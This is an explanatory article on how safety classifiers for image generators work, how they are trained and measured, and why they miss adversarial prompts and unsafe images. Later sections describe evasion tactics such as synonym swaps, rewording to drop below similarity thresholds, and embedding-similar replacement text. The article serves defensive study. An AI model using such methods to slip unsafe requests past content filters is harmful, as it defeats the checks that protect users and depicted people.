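# Why image-safety classifiers miss adversarial prompts and unsafe images

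## Where the filters sit and how a miss is counted

A text-to-image generator is a model that turns a written request, the prompt, into a picture. Companies that offer one to the public have a content policy that forbids material such as sexual images of real people, gore and extremist propaganda. They enforce it partly with safety classifiers, which are models that label text or images as allowed or not allowed. A prompt filter is a safety classifier that checks the prompt before an image is generated. An image filter checks an image, usually the finished one before it is shown to the user.

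A miss is an unsafe prompt or image that the filter labels safe, and a false block is a harmless one that it stops. Small error rates can still affect many images, because users of OpenAI's services alone make about 4 billion a week, according to company figures in CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026).

### The path of one request

Suppose a ChatGPT user uploads a photograph of a friend and asks for the same person in medieval armour. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document dated 8 September 2026, describes what happens next. A large language model checks the request against the policy, and if it finds a violation, the service refuses. Otherwise the request goes to the image system, where a monitor that OpenAI calls its safety reasoning model examines everything the generator will receive, including the photograph. The service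 also analyses the photograph and instruction together, which matters because an innocent picture and an innocent-sounding change can produce a malicious edit. If the monitor finds nothing, the generator makes the image. The monitor then examines the result, and the service displays or withholds it.

In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published in April, safety text classifiers performed the first check. By September, OpenAI described a language model with special safety prompts doing this instead. The last check has also become harder because Images 2.6, released on 4 November, can produce animated GIFs. A GIF can break the rules through its movement or the order of its frames, even if each frame alone is harmless. OpenAI added controls for GIFs, some of them stricter than those for still images, but acknowledged that such violations remain hard to detect, according to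 Arab 48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026).

Other companies use much the same order. Amazon's Nova Canvas filtered the prompt, generated the image, and filtered the output before returning it, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova Canvas* (2025). (AWS's *Nova Canvas* model card gave an end-of-life date of 30 September 2026.) Google Cloud also checks both prompt and image for its Gemini image models, and its list of error codes shows which content each check covers. Sexual content, violence and hate have codes for both. Dangerous content, toxic or vulgar language and personal information have codes for the prompt only, while the restriction on showing people or faces applies only to the image. Checking only the prompt makes sense for vulgarity, which is mostly a property of words. It is more concerning for dangerous content, because a request whose wording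 gets past the prompt filter meets no second check under that heading.

A prompt filter can stop a request before an image is generated, but it checks only the text. It is therefore weak against implicitly adversarial prompts, which read as harmless but yield unsafe images, whether or not the user intended them. An image filter checks the image itself. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) explains that the company's video generator has an output check in case someone gets around the input blocks.

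### Outside the generator and inside it

These are all external filters. They sit outside the generator and don't change its weights, the numbers set in training that determine what it produces. In Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, Google describes the filters on its text models as a barrier to harmful output that does not directly influence the model's behaviour. The model receives no feedback when a filter blocks a response, so it may well produce the same thing if given the same request again.

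Other measures change the generator itself. Black Forest Labs, which develops image models with downloadable weights, lists several in its *FLUX.2-dev* model card. The company removed sexual material and known child-abuse images from the training data, then fine-tuned the model repeatedly to suppress certain concepts. The resulting changes are in the weights, so every copy includes them, whereas the filters are separate software. The company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) acknowledges that other people can run such models without its oversight or appropriate safeguards, sometimes on consumer hardware. The FLUX.2-dev licence legally requires filters or manual review, but the model works just as well without them.

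It can be hard to tell from the outside whether the generator refused to make an image or a filter blocked it. In Google Cloud's interface, a generator refusal usually returns an ordinary text reply saying so, while a filter block returns its own code. Anyone measuring filters needs to separate the two, because a generator with stronger built-in safety makes fewer unsafe images and so gives its filters fewer chances to miss one.

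### What a filter computes

Many filters work on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts or images so that similar content lies close together. Some models place texts and images in one shared space, where the words "a blue backpack" are near pictures of blue backpacks. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings treated as arrows. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. AWS suggests this measure to customers who want to check that an image matches its prompt. A safety classifier can use embeddings to judge whether an image lies among forbidden ones.

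A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text, so a filter built on one can receive the policy, the request and the picture together and write a verdict. OpenAI's safety reasoning model is close to this. The company calls it multimodal and trained it to reason about the intent of a prompt and content policies.

Many classifiers produce a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the output counts as unsafe. According to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, Google blocks images from its Imagen models when they exceed set confidence scores. In an example from Google's text filters, a reply scored 0.72 out of 1 for the probability of harassment, which is "medium" on Google's scale. The filter blocked the reply because it was set to block scores of "low" and above. If the customer had chosen to block only "high" scores, the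 same reply would have gone through.

### Four counts and the measures they give

In a hypothetical test, a tester writes 1,000 prompts meant to produce forbidden images and runs them with blocking switched off, so each prompt yields one image. A grader, the person or model whose verdict counts as the truth, finds that 200 of the images break the policy. The tester then runs the image filter on all 1,000 images at a fixed threshold.

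| | Filter blocks | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grader: unsafe | 180 (caught) | 20 (misses) | 200 |
| Grader: safe | 40 (false blocks) | 760 (rightly passed) | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

The usual measures, which Google defines in its machine-learning course, are all fractions or averages of these counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---:|
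| Recall | share of unsafe images that the filter catches | 180 / 200 | 90% |
| Miss rate | share of unsafe images that it passes (1 − recall) | 20 / 200 | 10% |
| False-block rate | share of safe images that it stops | 40 / 800 | 5% |
| Precision | share of blocked images that are truly unsafe | 180 / 220 | 81.8% |
| F1 score | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.818 × 0.9 / (0.818 + 0.9) | 0.857 |
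| Accuracy | share of all verdicts that are right | 940 / 1,000 | 94% |

Accuracy is the least useful of these. A filter that passed everything would be 80% accurate here while missing every unsafe image, and its accuracy would be even higher if unsafe images were rarer. The F1 score is less misleading because it stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A filter that blocked all 1,000 pictures would have perfect recall but 20% precision, so its F1 score would be only 0.33.

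All the figures in the second table are for a single threshold. If the tester raises it so that the filter blocks 150 of the unsafe images and 10 of the safe ones, precision rises to about 94% and recall falls to 75%, even though the classifier hasn't changed. A miss rate therefore means little without the false-block rate, since any filter can reach zero misses by blocking everything. AWS reported both sides for Nova Canvas, which blocked 98.8% of harmful prompts and let 98.1% of harmless ones through on AWS's own test sets. OpenAI also reported both for Sora 2, as "not_unsafe" (recall) and "not_overrefuse" (the share of harmless content that isn't blocked).

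Precision can also improve while recall stays about the same. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a classifier that helps reviewers find images of child sexual abuse. Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that, in the company's early tests, it found roughly as many abusive images as the existing system while sending reviewers 48% fewer images. Finding the same number of abusive images among 48% fewer flags raises precision by a factor of about 1.9, which fits OpenAI's statement that the new classifier's flags were about twice as likely to be right.

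### Unsafe items or all prompts

The 20 misses in the invented test are 10% of the unsafe images. They are also 2% of the 1,000 prompts, and this second figure is the unsafe-shown rate: the share of all test prompts that end with an unsafe image reaching the user. With one image per prompt, the two are linked by a simple product:

unsafe-shown rate = share of prompts that yield an unsafe image × miss rate

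In this example, the unsafe-shown rate is 20% × 10% = 2%. If the company retrains its generator so that the same prompts yield only 50 unsafe images, and the filter misses 10 of them, the miss rate doubles to 20% but the unsafe-shown rate halves to 1%. The rates move in opposite directions because the miss rate measures only the filter, while the unsafe-shown rate measures the generator and filters together on that set of prompts.

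Companies have published miss rates both as a share of unsafe images and as a share of the whole test set. In its April test of Images 2.0, OpenAI counted 27 undetected images, which were 3.9% of the 685 unsafe images but 0.9% of all 3,112. The September results for Images 2.5 are shares of all prompts, so comparing them with April's 3.9% would make a change of denominator look like progress.

Misses are harder to count when the system includes a prompt filter, because in live use a request that the filter stops never becomes a picture, and nobody knows whether that picture would have been unsafe. OpenAI's April test avoided this problem by generating the images, grading them, and then working out whether each filter would have caught the case. The grader was a model, and OpenAI took the consensus of ten judgements. Under this method, a harmless-sounding prompt counts as a miss for the prompt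 filter if its picture is unsafe. A test that grades prompts by their wording alone would record no error, so two published miss rates for prompt filters may not measure the same thing.

The miss rate also depends on whether misses are counted per image or per prompt. Google's Imagen can return several pictures for one request, and if the filter blocks two out of four, the user still receives the other two. If each displayed picture had an independent 2% chance of being unsafe, about 7.8% of four-picture requests would show at least one unsafe picture, nearly four times the per-image rate.

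### Why neither rate describes ordinary use

Multiplying an unsafe-shown rate by 4 billion images a week would give a meaningless result, because the test prompts are hard cases that OpenAI designed to produce violations. OpenAI warns that its figures do not represent how often such prompts arise in production traffic. According to Arab 48, it also said that its results for Images 2.6, which it tested on 3,077 difficult prompts, do not measure how often forbidden content reaches users.

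Even with the same classifier and threshold, a different mix of requests changes these results. In a hypothetical million requests of ordinary traffic, 100 would yield an unsafe image. At a miss rate of 10%, the hypothetical filter would let ten of those images reach users, or one per 100,000 requests, compared with one per 50 in the test. Its precision would also fall sharply. It would catch 90 unsafe images, but at a 5% false-block rate it would also block 49,995 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about one blocked image in 550 would be unsafe.

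Even the 10% may not apply to ordinary use. People who don't disguise a forbidden request may be easier to catch than the testers were, while accidental unsafe pictures may involve subjects no tester thought of. To find how often it displays unsafe pictures, a company would need a grader to examine a random sample of the pictures it has displayed. The sample would have to be very large. If one displayed picture in 100,000 were unsafe, a grader would find an average of one in a sample of 100,000. OpenAI reports no count from such a sample in its system cards for Images 2.0 or Images 2.5.

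## How prompt and image classifiers are trained

To build a safety classifier, a developer usually writes a policy, collects examples of allowed and forbidden content, labels them, chooses a model, adjusts the model to reduce its loss (a measure of its errors), and sets a threshold. Traditionally, the classifier is not given the written policy. It has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. Newer classifiers receive the policy as text along with each image, but they are still trained on labelled examples, so the choice of examples affects what they catch.

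### From a policy to labelled examples

Safety policies divide unsafe content into categories, which vary between developers. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which compares image filters on about 10,000 images, borrows eleven categories from the rules for OpenAI's DALL·E generator: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, politics, health and spam. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) defines nine, which include animal cruelty and disasters but not politics, deception or spam. Each *LlavaGuard* category has a guideline listing what an image should not show and what it may show, so the policy can forbid most nudity but permit it in medical teaching.

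Training examples are hard to find in the right proportions. Helff and colleagues started from the Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID), a collection of images with moral ratings. Most of its images showed violence or hate, a few showed self-harm or animal cruelty, and almost none showed sexual content. The researchers therefore searched Google and Bing until they had at least 100 images in each category.

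People then label the images. For UnsafeBench, two annotators judged each image independently, and a third gave an opinion where they disagreed. Their agreement was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The annotators were three of the paper's authors, working from written definitions, so they probably disagreed more because the images were hard to judge than because they were careless. A classifier trained on such labels learns the majority's view of the images that annotators disagreed on.

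### What the loss rewards

During training, the model gives each example a probability *p* of being unsafe. The label *y* is 1 if the example is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The standard loss for one example is the cross-entropy:

loss = −[*y* × ln(*p*) + (1 − *y*) × ln(1 − *p*)]

For an unsafe image, only the first term counts. The loss is 0.11 if the model gave a probability of 0.9 that the image is unsafe, and 2.30 if it gave 0.1. For a safe image, these two losses are swapped. The training program averages the loss over a batch of examples, calculates how a small change in each adjustable number would affect that average, and changes the numbers to lower it. It then repeats these steps with the next batch.

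The formula contains the label but not the reason for it. A simple classifier shows what follows from this. It multiplies each feature of the image, *x*ⱼ, by a weight, *w*ⱼ, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability. The slope of the loss for each weight is then:

∂loss / ∂*w*ⱼ = (*p* − *y*) × *x*ⱼ

If the weights and the constant start at zero, *p* is 0.5 for every example. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, the first training step changes each weight in proportion to the feature's average in the unsafe images minus its average in the safe ones. Any feature that is more common among the unsafe images gets a positive weight, whether or not it has anything to do with the policy.

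In a hypothetical training set, blood appears in 80% of the unsafe images and 5% of the safe ones. The developer took most of the unsafe images from news sites, so 90% of them are photographs, compared with 40% of the safe ones. The differences between unsafe and safe images are 0.75 for blood and 0.50 for photographs, so the weight for "photograph" starts growing two-thirds as fast as the weight for "blood". A bloody painting will then score lower than a photograph of the same scene. Later training steps may shrink the weight for "photograph", but lowering the loss will preserve the cue as long as it still helps separate the training examples.

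A classifier also learns from the loss which images to let through. Qu and colleagues trained eleven small classifiers, one for each category of unsafe image, on all the training images. For each classifier, they labelled an image safe if it was unsafe only under another category. The violence classifier therefore learned to pass non-violent pornography, which leaves a gap unless another classifier checks for it.

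### Word lists and stored concepts

The simplest prompt filter compares the words of the prompt with a list and blocks any match. It needs no training, and it catches only the words on the list, in the forms listed. Boykis (2022), who had worked on content moderation, writes in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* that such lists can become enormous.

Embeddings let a filter catch near matches. *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method for prompts, in which the filter compares the prompt's embedding with those of a fixed set of unsafe prompts and discards the prompt if it is too close to any of them.

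The best-known version for images is the filter that came with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model released in 2022. It uses embeddings from CLIP, a model that learned a shared space for texts and images from captioned pictures. For an image embedding *v* and a stored concept embedding *c*, the filter computes the cosine similarity:

cos(*v*, *c*) = (*v* · *c*) / (‖*v*‖ × ‖*c*‖)

Here *v* · *c* is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖*v*‖ is the length of *v*. The filter blocks the image if its similarity to any stored concept exceeds the threshold for that concept. The code published by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has 17 of these concepts and three "special care" concepts. The special care concepts cannot block an image by themselves, but if the image's similarity to one of them exceeds its threshold, the filter adds 0.01 to the image's scores for the other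 17.

Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses three. Suppose the image embedding is (2, 1, 2) and the concept embedding is (1, 2, 2). The sum of products is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, and both embeddings have length 3, so the similarity is 8/9, or about 0.889. If the threshold is 0.895, the image passes by 0.006. If the image also triggers a special-care concept, its score rises to 0.899 and the filter blocks it.

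The 17 concepts and their thresholds are fixed numbers in this code. Nobody trains them on labelled images, although CLIP itself was trained extensively. The code doesn't name the concepts, which makes the filter's mistakes hard to explain. Boykis once received a black rectangle instead of a picture of dolphins and could only conclude that the image was close to one of the stored concepts. The concepts are all sexual, so none of them matches a picture of a massacre, and lowering the thresholds would block such a picture only by accident.

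### Training a small part or the whole network

Qu and colleagues studied the documentation and training data of five pre-2025 image classifiers and worked out which of the eleven categories each one covered.

| Classifier | Trained part | Training data | Categories covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's filter | none | none (20 stored concepts) | sexual |
| NSFW_Detector | small network on CLIP features | part of LAION-400M, a collection of web images | sexual, harassment |
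| MultiHeaded | five linear layers on CLIP features | 800 AI-generated images | sexual, violence, shocking, hate, politics |
| Q16 | two text embeddings | 2,941 images from SMID | all except sexual and spam |
| NudeNet | whole network | about 160,000 images with automatic labels | sexual |

NSFW_Detector and MultiHeaded use "frozen" CLIP features, meaning their developers left CLIP's weights unchanged and trained only a small part on top. In MultiHeaded, that part is five linear layers, one per category, each of which computes a weighted sum of features, as in the blood example. NSFW_Detector uses a multi-layer perceptron, which is a short stack of such layers with a simple non-linear step between them. This approach needs little data because CLIP already turns an image into useful features, and the trained part only has to learn how to weigh them. But it can't recover details that CLIP's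 features leave out. If two symbols look different to a person but have nearly the same CLIP embedding, a linear layer will give them nearly the same score.

Developers can do the same with prompts. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on frozen CLIP text embeddings, using prompts labelled malicious or benign. Their loss moves prompts with the same label closer together and prompts with different labels further apart. Their system judges a new prompt by comparing it with groups of stored harmful and benign examples, rather than with a single forbidden concept. The stored groups include violence and sexual content, and the system can detect a harm with no group of its own only if it resembles one of the others.

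Q16 leaves CLIP frozen and trains only the text embeddings that images are compared with. Its developers began with two sentences, one stating that an image is positive and the other that it is negative. They converted these into embeddings, then repeatedly adjusted them so that one moved closer to morally positive images and the other to morally negative images. The adjusted embeddings no longer correspond to any English sentence. Q16 gives a new image the label of whichever embedding is closer.

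Q16's training data explain much of its coverage. Helff and colleagues found that SMID, the dataset it was trained on, contains almost no sexual images, and Qu and colleagues list sexual content as one of the two categories that Q16 does not support. Many researchers therefore run Q16 together with NudeNet. Q16's developers also used only images with moral ratings above 3.5 or below 2.5, which left out the images in between, which are the hardest to judge.

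NudeNet's developers trained an Xception image-recognition network from scratch, using only 160,000 images that include pornography, hentai, other drawings and neutral pictures. Many show sexual content, the one unsafe category NudeNet covers, but none were chosen to show violence, hate or self-harm.

In a small test on newer images, *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three filters with the consensus of two people who labelled 400 generated images. Stable Diffusion's filter agreed with the consensus on 59.0% of the images, MultiHeaded on 73.5%, and OpenAI's Moderation API, a commercial service, on 89.2%. These figures measure accuracy, not recall. Stable Diffusion's filter may have scored low as much because it covers only one category as because it made errors within that category.

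### Models that receive the policy as text

When a vision-language model classifies an image according to a written policy, it assigns a probability to each word it might produce next. Training again uses cross-entropy, but here the loss is −ln of the probability the model assigned to the correct word.

General vision-language models can classify unsafe images without further training, though often badly. Helff and colleagues tested LLaVA-OneVision, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and found that it caught 29.2% of the unsafe images in their test set. LlavaGuard, which they made by fine-tuning the same model, caught 91.4%. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the second figure is weak evidence of how well LlavaGuard handles unfamiliar material. The dataset had 5,466 samples, 4,571 of them for training. People assigned the safety ratings and categories,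 and a model wrote explanations to fit them. LlavaGuard was trained on all three, so it outputs a rating, a category and a reason.

Google used a more automated method for ShieldGemma 2, a 4-billion-parameter model with policies on sexually explicit content, dangerous content, and violence and gore. *ShieldGemma 2* (Google's ShieldGemma Team, 2025) describes a program that builds trees of topics, contexts, regions and image styles, then combines one branch from each into a description. An Imagen model turns the description into a picture. The team generated about 10,000 synthetic images per policy this way, including styles such as pixel art that a web search for unsafe images might rarely return.

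The ShieldGemma 2 team added 120,000 real images from a collection of about 10 billion. It ran a text classifier on the captions and kept images whose captions scored above a 0.1 probability of breaking a policy. This method would have missed unsafe photographs with harmless captions. Google's Gemini model then labelled the training images, using the policy and a few examples. This saved the cost of human annotation, but ShieldGemma 2 learns from Gemini's labels even when they are wrong.

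To get more borderline cases, the ShieldGemma Team looked for image descriptions on which an earlier, text-only ShieldGemma disagreed with a much larger Gemini grader, and generated images from them. Training on these images raised the F1 score from 91.3% to 93.7% for dangerous content and from 82.3% to 85.0% for violence, but made no difference for sexual content. The test images all came from Google's own synthetic pipeline.

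The answer is "Yes" or "No", but ShieldGemma 2 can also give a score that an operator compares with a threshold:

score = (e^(LL(Yes)/*T*) + α) / (e^(LL(Yes)/*T*) + e^(LL(No)/*T*) + 2α)

LL is the logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. If *T* is 1 and α is 0, the score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". For example, probabilities of 0.30 for "Yes" and 0.60 for "No" give a score of 0.33. Raising either *T* or α moves scores closer to 0.5.

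The French company Mistral released a newer model of this kind, Shieldstral, in July 2026. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, trained the 3-billion-parameter model on about 54.1 million samples, each containing a yes-or-no question about a text, an image or both. This format let them combine datasets that categorize unsafe content in incompatible ways. The model uses the same kind of score as ShieldGemma 2, with a threshold of 0.5, and averaged an F1 score of 83.8% on three image-safety benchmarks.

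Only 4.5 million of the samples include images. The image questions cover 14 subcategories of sexual content, violence, hate and illegal content. Many of the safe examples come from ordinary image collections. The text samples come from work on toxicity, hate speech, chatbot misuse and the quality of replies. They are useful for spotting plainly abusive prompts, but their labels describe the words, not the picture a generator would make from them.

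Calvi and colleagues also used a language model to check the labels in public text datasets, and removed samples where it disagreed. This should remove many errors, but it would also remove correctly labelled samples that the checking model gets wrong, which are likely to include some of the hardest cases.

Because these models take the policy as text, an operator can ask about categories the models never trained on. *FVH-Bench* (2026) tested ShieldGemma 2 and Shieldstral with the same policy, which covers ten kinds of risk, including health misinformation and chemical and biological hazards. ShieldGemma 2 will answer, but Google fine-tuned it only for its original three policies. Google also did not design it to judge images in which a harmless picture becomes unsafe when combined with the words written on it.

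### Training on changed policies

A model can receive a policy and still not learn to use it. If every training image of a weapon has the label "unsafe", the model can reach a low loss by recognising weapons, without using the policy.

Helff and colleagues addressed this by changing the policy but not the image. They took images that broke a rule, rewrote the policy to permit that category, and changed the label from unsafe to safe. They called these samples policy exceptions. In other samples, they permitted up to three unrelated categories and kept the original label, so that the model could not learn to answer "safe" whenever the policy contained an exception.

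The cross-entropy formula shows why this works. Suppose an image appears twice, labeled "unsafe" under one policy and "safe" under another. A model that looks only at the image must give the same probability both times. Its average loss is lowest when that probability is 0.5, where the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The model can get a lower loss only by using the text of the policy.

Shieldstral's training applies the same principle to the question the classifier is asked. For a text that describes kidnapping, the training set might include one question about kidnapping, with the answer "yes", and another about physical violence, with the answer "no". Calvi and colleagues used a language model to write 4.4 million text samples. It turned safe passages into unsafe ones in a chosen category and also asked about a neighbouring category. In a test on text categories that differed from those in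 training, adding these samples raised recall from 46.0% to 95.0% but lowered precision from 90.8% to 75.9%. Blending the weights of several versions of the model then raised precision to 92.0% and lowered recall to 85.7%.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, went further and put the comparison into the loss. They had three vision-language models record facts about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon or a medical setting, and took a majority vote. The facts cover nudity, violence, regulated goods, brands, cultural taboos, personal information and harmful text. Fixed rules then turned those facts into a label under each policy. This separates what is in the image from whether it is allowed, so a developer can trace a wrong label to a mistaken fact or a badly written rule.

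From these labels, Song and colleagues built pairs of prompts with the same image, one under a policy that blocks it and one under a policy that permits it. Besides cross-entropy, they used a pair loss:

pair loss = max(0, *m* − [*s*(block) − *s*(permit)])

Here *s* is the model's score for answering "unsafe" under each policy, and *m* is the gap the developers want between the two scores. If *m* is 1 and the scores are 2.0 and 1.6, the gap is 0.4 and the loss is 0.6. The loss reaches zero only when the gap is at least 1. If the model gives an image the same score under both policies, the loss is *m*.

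The same researchers tested whether existing models change their verdict when they should. Their measure, out of 100, gives credit only if a model judges the same image correctly under both the blocking and the permitting policy. ShieldGemma 2 scored 4.5, and the 7-billion-parameter PolicyShiftGuard scored 72.1. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ShieldGemma 2, because it is meant to receive one policy per request but received seven at once, and because the researchers who designed the test also built PolicyShiftGuard. But Google's general-purpose Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.6 under the same conditions, so the format alone doesn't explain the gap. PolicyShiftGuard did worse on unfamiliar rules, with an F1 score of 86.8% on the kinds of policy it had trained on and 67.0% on policies that the researchers had held back.

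Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* that fine-tuning on a single policy made models in their tests overfit to that policy and follow other instructions less well. They first taught a model to describe unsafe images without judging them. For about 100,000 images, one model wrote a cautious caption and a more permissive model added the details the first had left out. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding answers whose verdict matched the label under the stated policy. Reinforcement learning does not guarantee flexibility, however, since a version trained with that stage alone scored only 4.0 on the test by Song and colleagues.

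### What is public about the reasoning monitors

OpenAI's safety reasoning model, which checks requests and images in ChatGPT, belongs to the same family, but the company has published much less about it. OpenAI said in its 2025 announcement that it first trained the model with reinforcement learning on policy-labelling tasks, rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts. The model learned to reason from a policy to a verdict, so OpenAI can change the policy without retraining the model. For image generation and Sora 2, it evaluates outputs step by step as the system produces them. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power.

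A new category can therefore start as a new written policy. In April 2026, OpenAI wrote a version of its biological-risk policy specifically for images, because an expert had found that a few pictures from Images 2.0 could give a novice some help with dangerous substances. OpenAI tested the monitor on 772 images in this category and said its recall and precision were comparable to those of the company's text systems, but did not give the figures. Neither the 2025 announcement nor the April system card states how many examples the monitor trained on, how many of them were images, or what the full policies say.

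Outsiders can examine a related model, gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in two sizes with downloadable weights. The user supplies the policy that the model applies. It classifies only text, so it could filter prompts but not images. According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, both sizes had an F1 score of 82.9% on a public set of moderation examples from 2022, compared with 82.8% for the internal model. This is some evidence that the open and internal models perform similarly on text, but it provides no evidence about images.

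Large labelled datasets are still useful, even though gpt-oss-safeguard can read a policy directly. OpenAI acknowledges that a traditional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it, especially on complex risks. OpenAI also combines the two approaches. For biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers with high recall select potentially relevant content, and a slower reasoning model applies the policy only to what they select. The reasoning model therefore never reviews anything the small classifiers miss.

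## Why prompt classifiers miss new wording

A prompt filter has to predict from the prompt what the image will show. It can fail because it learned the vocabulary of unsafe requests rather than what they describe, or because its measure of similarity is crude. It can also fail because the generator interprets the prompt differently from the filter or adds something the prompt didn't mention. Better training helps with vocabulary and similarity, but less with the generator's behaviour, which the filter can't observe from the prompt.

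### Learning words instead of scenes

A prompt classifier can learn to rely on particular words, just as an image classifier can learn to rely on photographic style. Suppose a simple classifier adds up a weight for each word, starting from a constant of −2, and converts the total into a probability. Because "corpse" and "blood" were common in its unsafe training examples, they have weights of 2.5 and 2.2. A prompt containing both totals 2.7, or a 94% probability of being unsafe. A prompt that describes the same scene in words that were rare in the training examples, with weights near zero, stays at about −2, or 12%. If the classifier blocks prompts above 50%, it misses this one. It also blocks a request for a still life of a blood orange, because the word "blood" alone raises the probability to 55%.

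Embeddings reduce the problem because synonyms tend to lie close together. In *Latent Guard*, Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the problem remains. They had a language model write unsafe prompts around harmful concepts, along with safe versions of the same sentences, and then replaced each concept with a synonym. Half the test prompts were safe, so a filter that passed everything would be 50% accurate. With synonyms, the accuracy of a word list fell from 80.5% to 54.9%, while that of their filter, Latent Guard, fell from 86.8% to 82.8%.

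The safe versions explain much of that difference. In one training pair, "a man gets murdered" becomes "a man gets kissed", so the filter cannot tell the two apart by the man or the sentence structure. Liu and colleagues also trained a version without the safe sentences and measured AUROC, the probability that a filter scores a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one (0.5 is guessing). Without the safe sentences, AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.922 on the original wording and from 0.914 to 0.607 on synonyms. That version still recognised the wording it had trained on but had learned little about the concepts.

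### The similarity score can fall while the meaning stays

When a filter compares a prompt's embedding with that of a forbidden concept, the rest of the prompt also affects the similarity. In a simplified case, suppose the prompt's embedding is the sum of a vector of length 1 for the forbidden concept and a perpendicular vector for unrelated content. If the unrelated vector has length 0.5, the cosine similarity to the concept is 1/√1.25, or about 0.89. If it has length 1, the similarity is 1/√2, or about 0.71. A filter with a threshold of 0.8 blocks the first prompt and passes the second, although both contain the same forbidden concept.

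Zhang and colleagues, who developed Disciplined Diffusion, describe the same weakness, in which small changes in wording can move a prompt's score just below the threshold without changing its meaning. Lowering the threshold doesn't help much, because the scores of safe and unsafe prompts overlap. In the test by Liu and colleagues, a filter based on plain CLIP similarity classified only 62.8% of prompts correctly, even when the unsafe ones explicitly named a listed concept.

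Zhang and colleagues compare prompts with groups of examples. This should help, because rewording a prompt may make it less similar to one forbidden concept but is less likely to make it resemble harmless prompts as a group. Their system removed 96.7% to 99.7% of detected nudity on four sets of prompts, but it also blurs parts of the finished image, so these figures don't measure the effect of the comparison alone.

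### The filter and the generator use different encoders

The generator also converts the prompt into embeddings, using a text encoder, and bases the picture on them. A separate prompt filter usually has its own, smaller encoder. Two prompts can therefore have very different embeddings in the filter but almost identical ones in the generator, so the filter's judgment of a prompt may not match the picture the generator makes from it.

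In *InGuard*, Wang, Li and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) tested whether prompt classifiers work better when they share an image generator's encoder. They trained classifiers to grade prompts for sexual content and gore and to recognise restricted cartoon characters. Two used separate encoders, and five used the encoders of current image generators. The better of the two with separate encoders misgraded 9.3% of prompts for sexual content and raised false alarms on 8.0% of harmless prompts. The five using generators' encoders misgraded 6.2–7.0% and raised false alarms on 3.8–6.6%.

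The improvement is consistent, but it may not come from sharing the encoder. The separate classifiers have fewer than 300 million parameters, while several of the generators' encoders have 4 to 8 billion, so size alone could explain it. The researchers would have needed to test a separate encoder of similar size to find out.

Older results suggest that sharing the generator's encoder isn't enough for a classifier to catch adversarial prompts. Liu and colleagues tested prompts in which they replaced the harmful concept with text that the encoder represents similarly. Classifying these prompts by plain similarity in the encoder's space was 50.4% accurate, no better than guessing. Latent Guard, which adds a trained layer to the encoder, was 82.9% accurate.

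In *Seeing It Before It Happens*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) plotted the text embeddings of ordinary sexual prompts and adversarial versions of them in two dimensions, and the two groups separated clearly. When they plotted signals that the generator computes while forming the picture, the groups overlapped. This suggests that the two kinds of prompt become alike only after the text encoder has processed them. However, a two-dimensional plot is weak evidence, and the generator was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early model.

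The same prompts also produce unsafe images at different rates in different generators. When Wang and colleagues ran their pornographic prompts through five current generators, the share of images that a vision-language model flagged ranged from 30.5% for FLUX.2-klein to 76.9% for HunyuanImage-2.1. A filter that checks only the text gives the same result for a prompt whichever generator is used, so its miss rate may change when a company replaces its generator, even if users write the same prompts.

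More capable generators may also make more prompts dangerous. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran risky prompts in 14 categories through eight generators and counted a prompt as successful if at least one of two images was unsafe. For illegal trade, the share of successful prompts rose from 52.6% with Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 91.6% with Stable Diffusion 3. The newer model may be better at drawing complicated scenes, but the researchers had also removed prompts that failed on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, which favours high rates for those two. Three other generators not used for this selection still averaged 88% to 90% across all categories, compared with 79% for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

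### Harm that the prompt doesn't mention

Even a filter that interpreted every word correctly would pass some prompts that produce unsafe pictures. Zhao, Chen and colleagues give the example of "zombie" in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (2026). The word is harmless as text, but a generator may add gore because zombies and gore often appear together in pictures. Such a prompt is implicitly adversarial even if the user only wanted a Halloween card. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) uses a test set of 50 short prompts that are harmless as text but known to reliably produce nude images.

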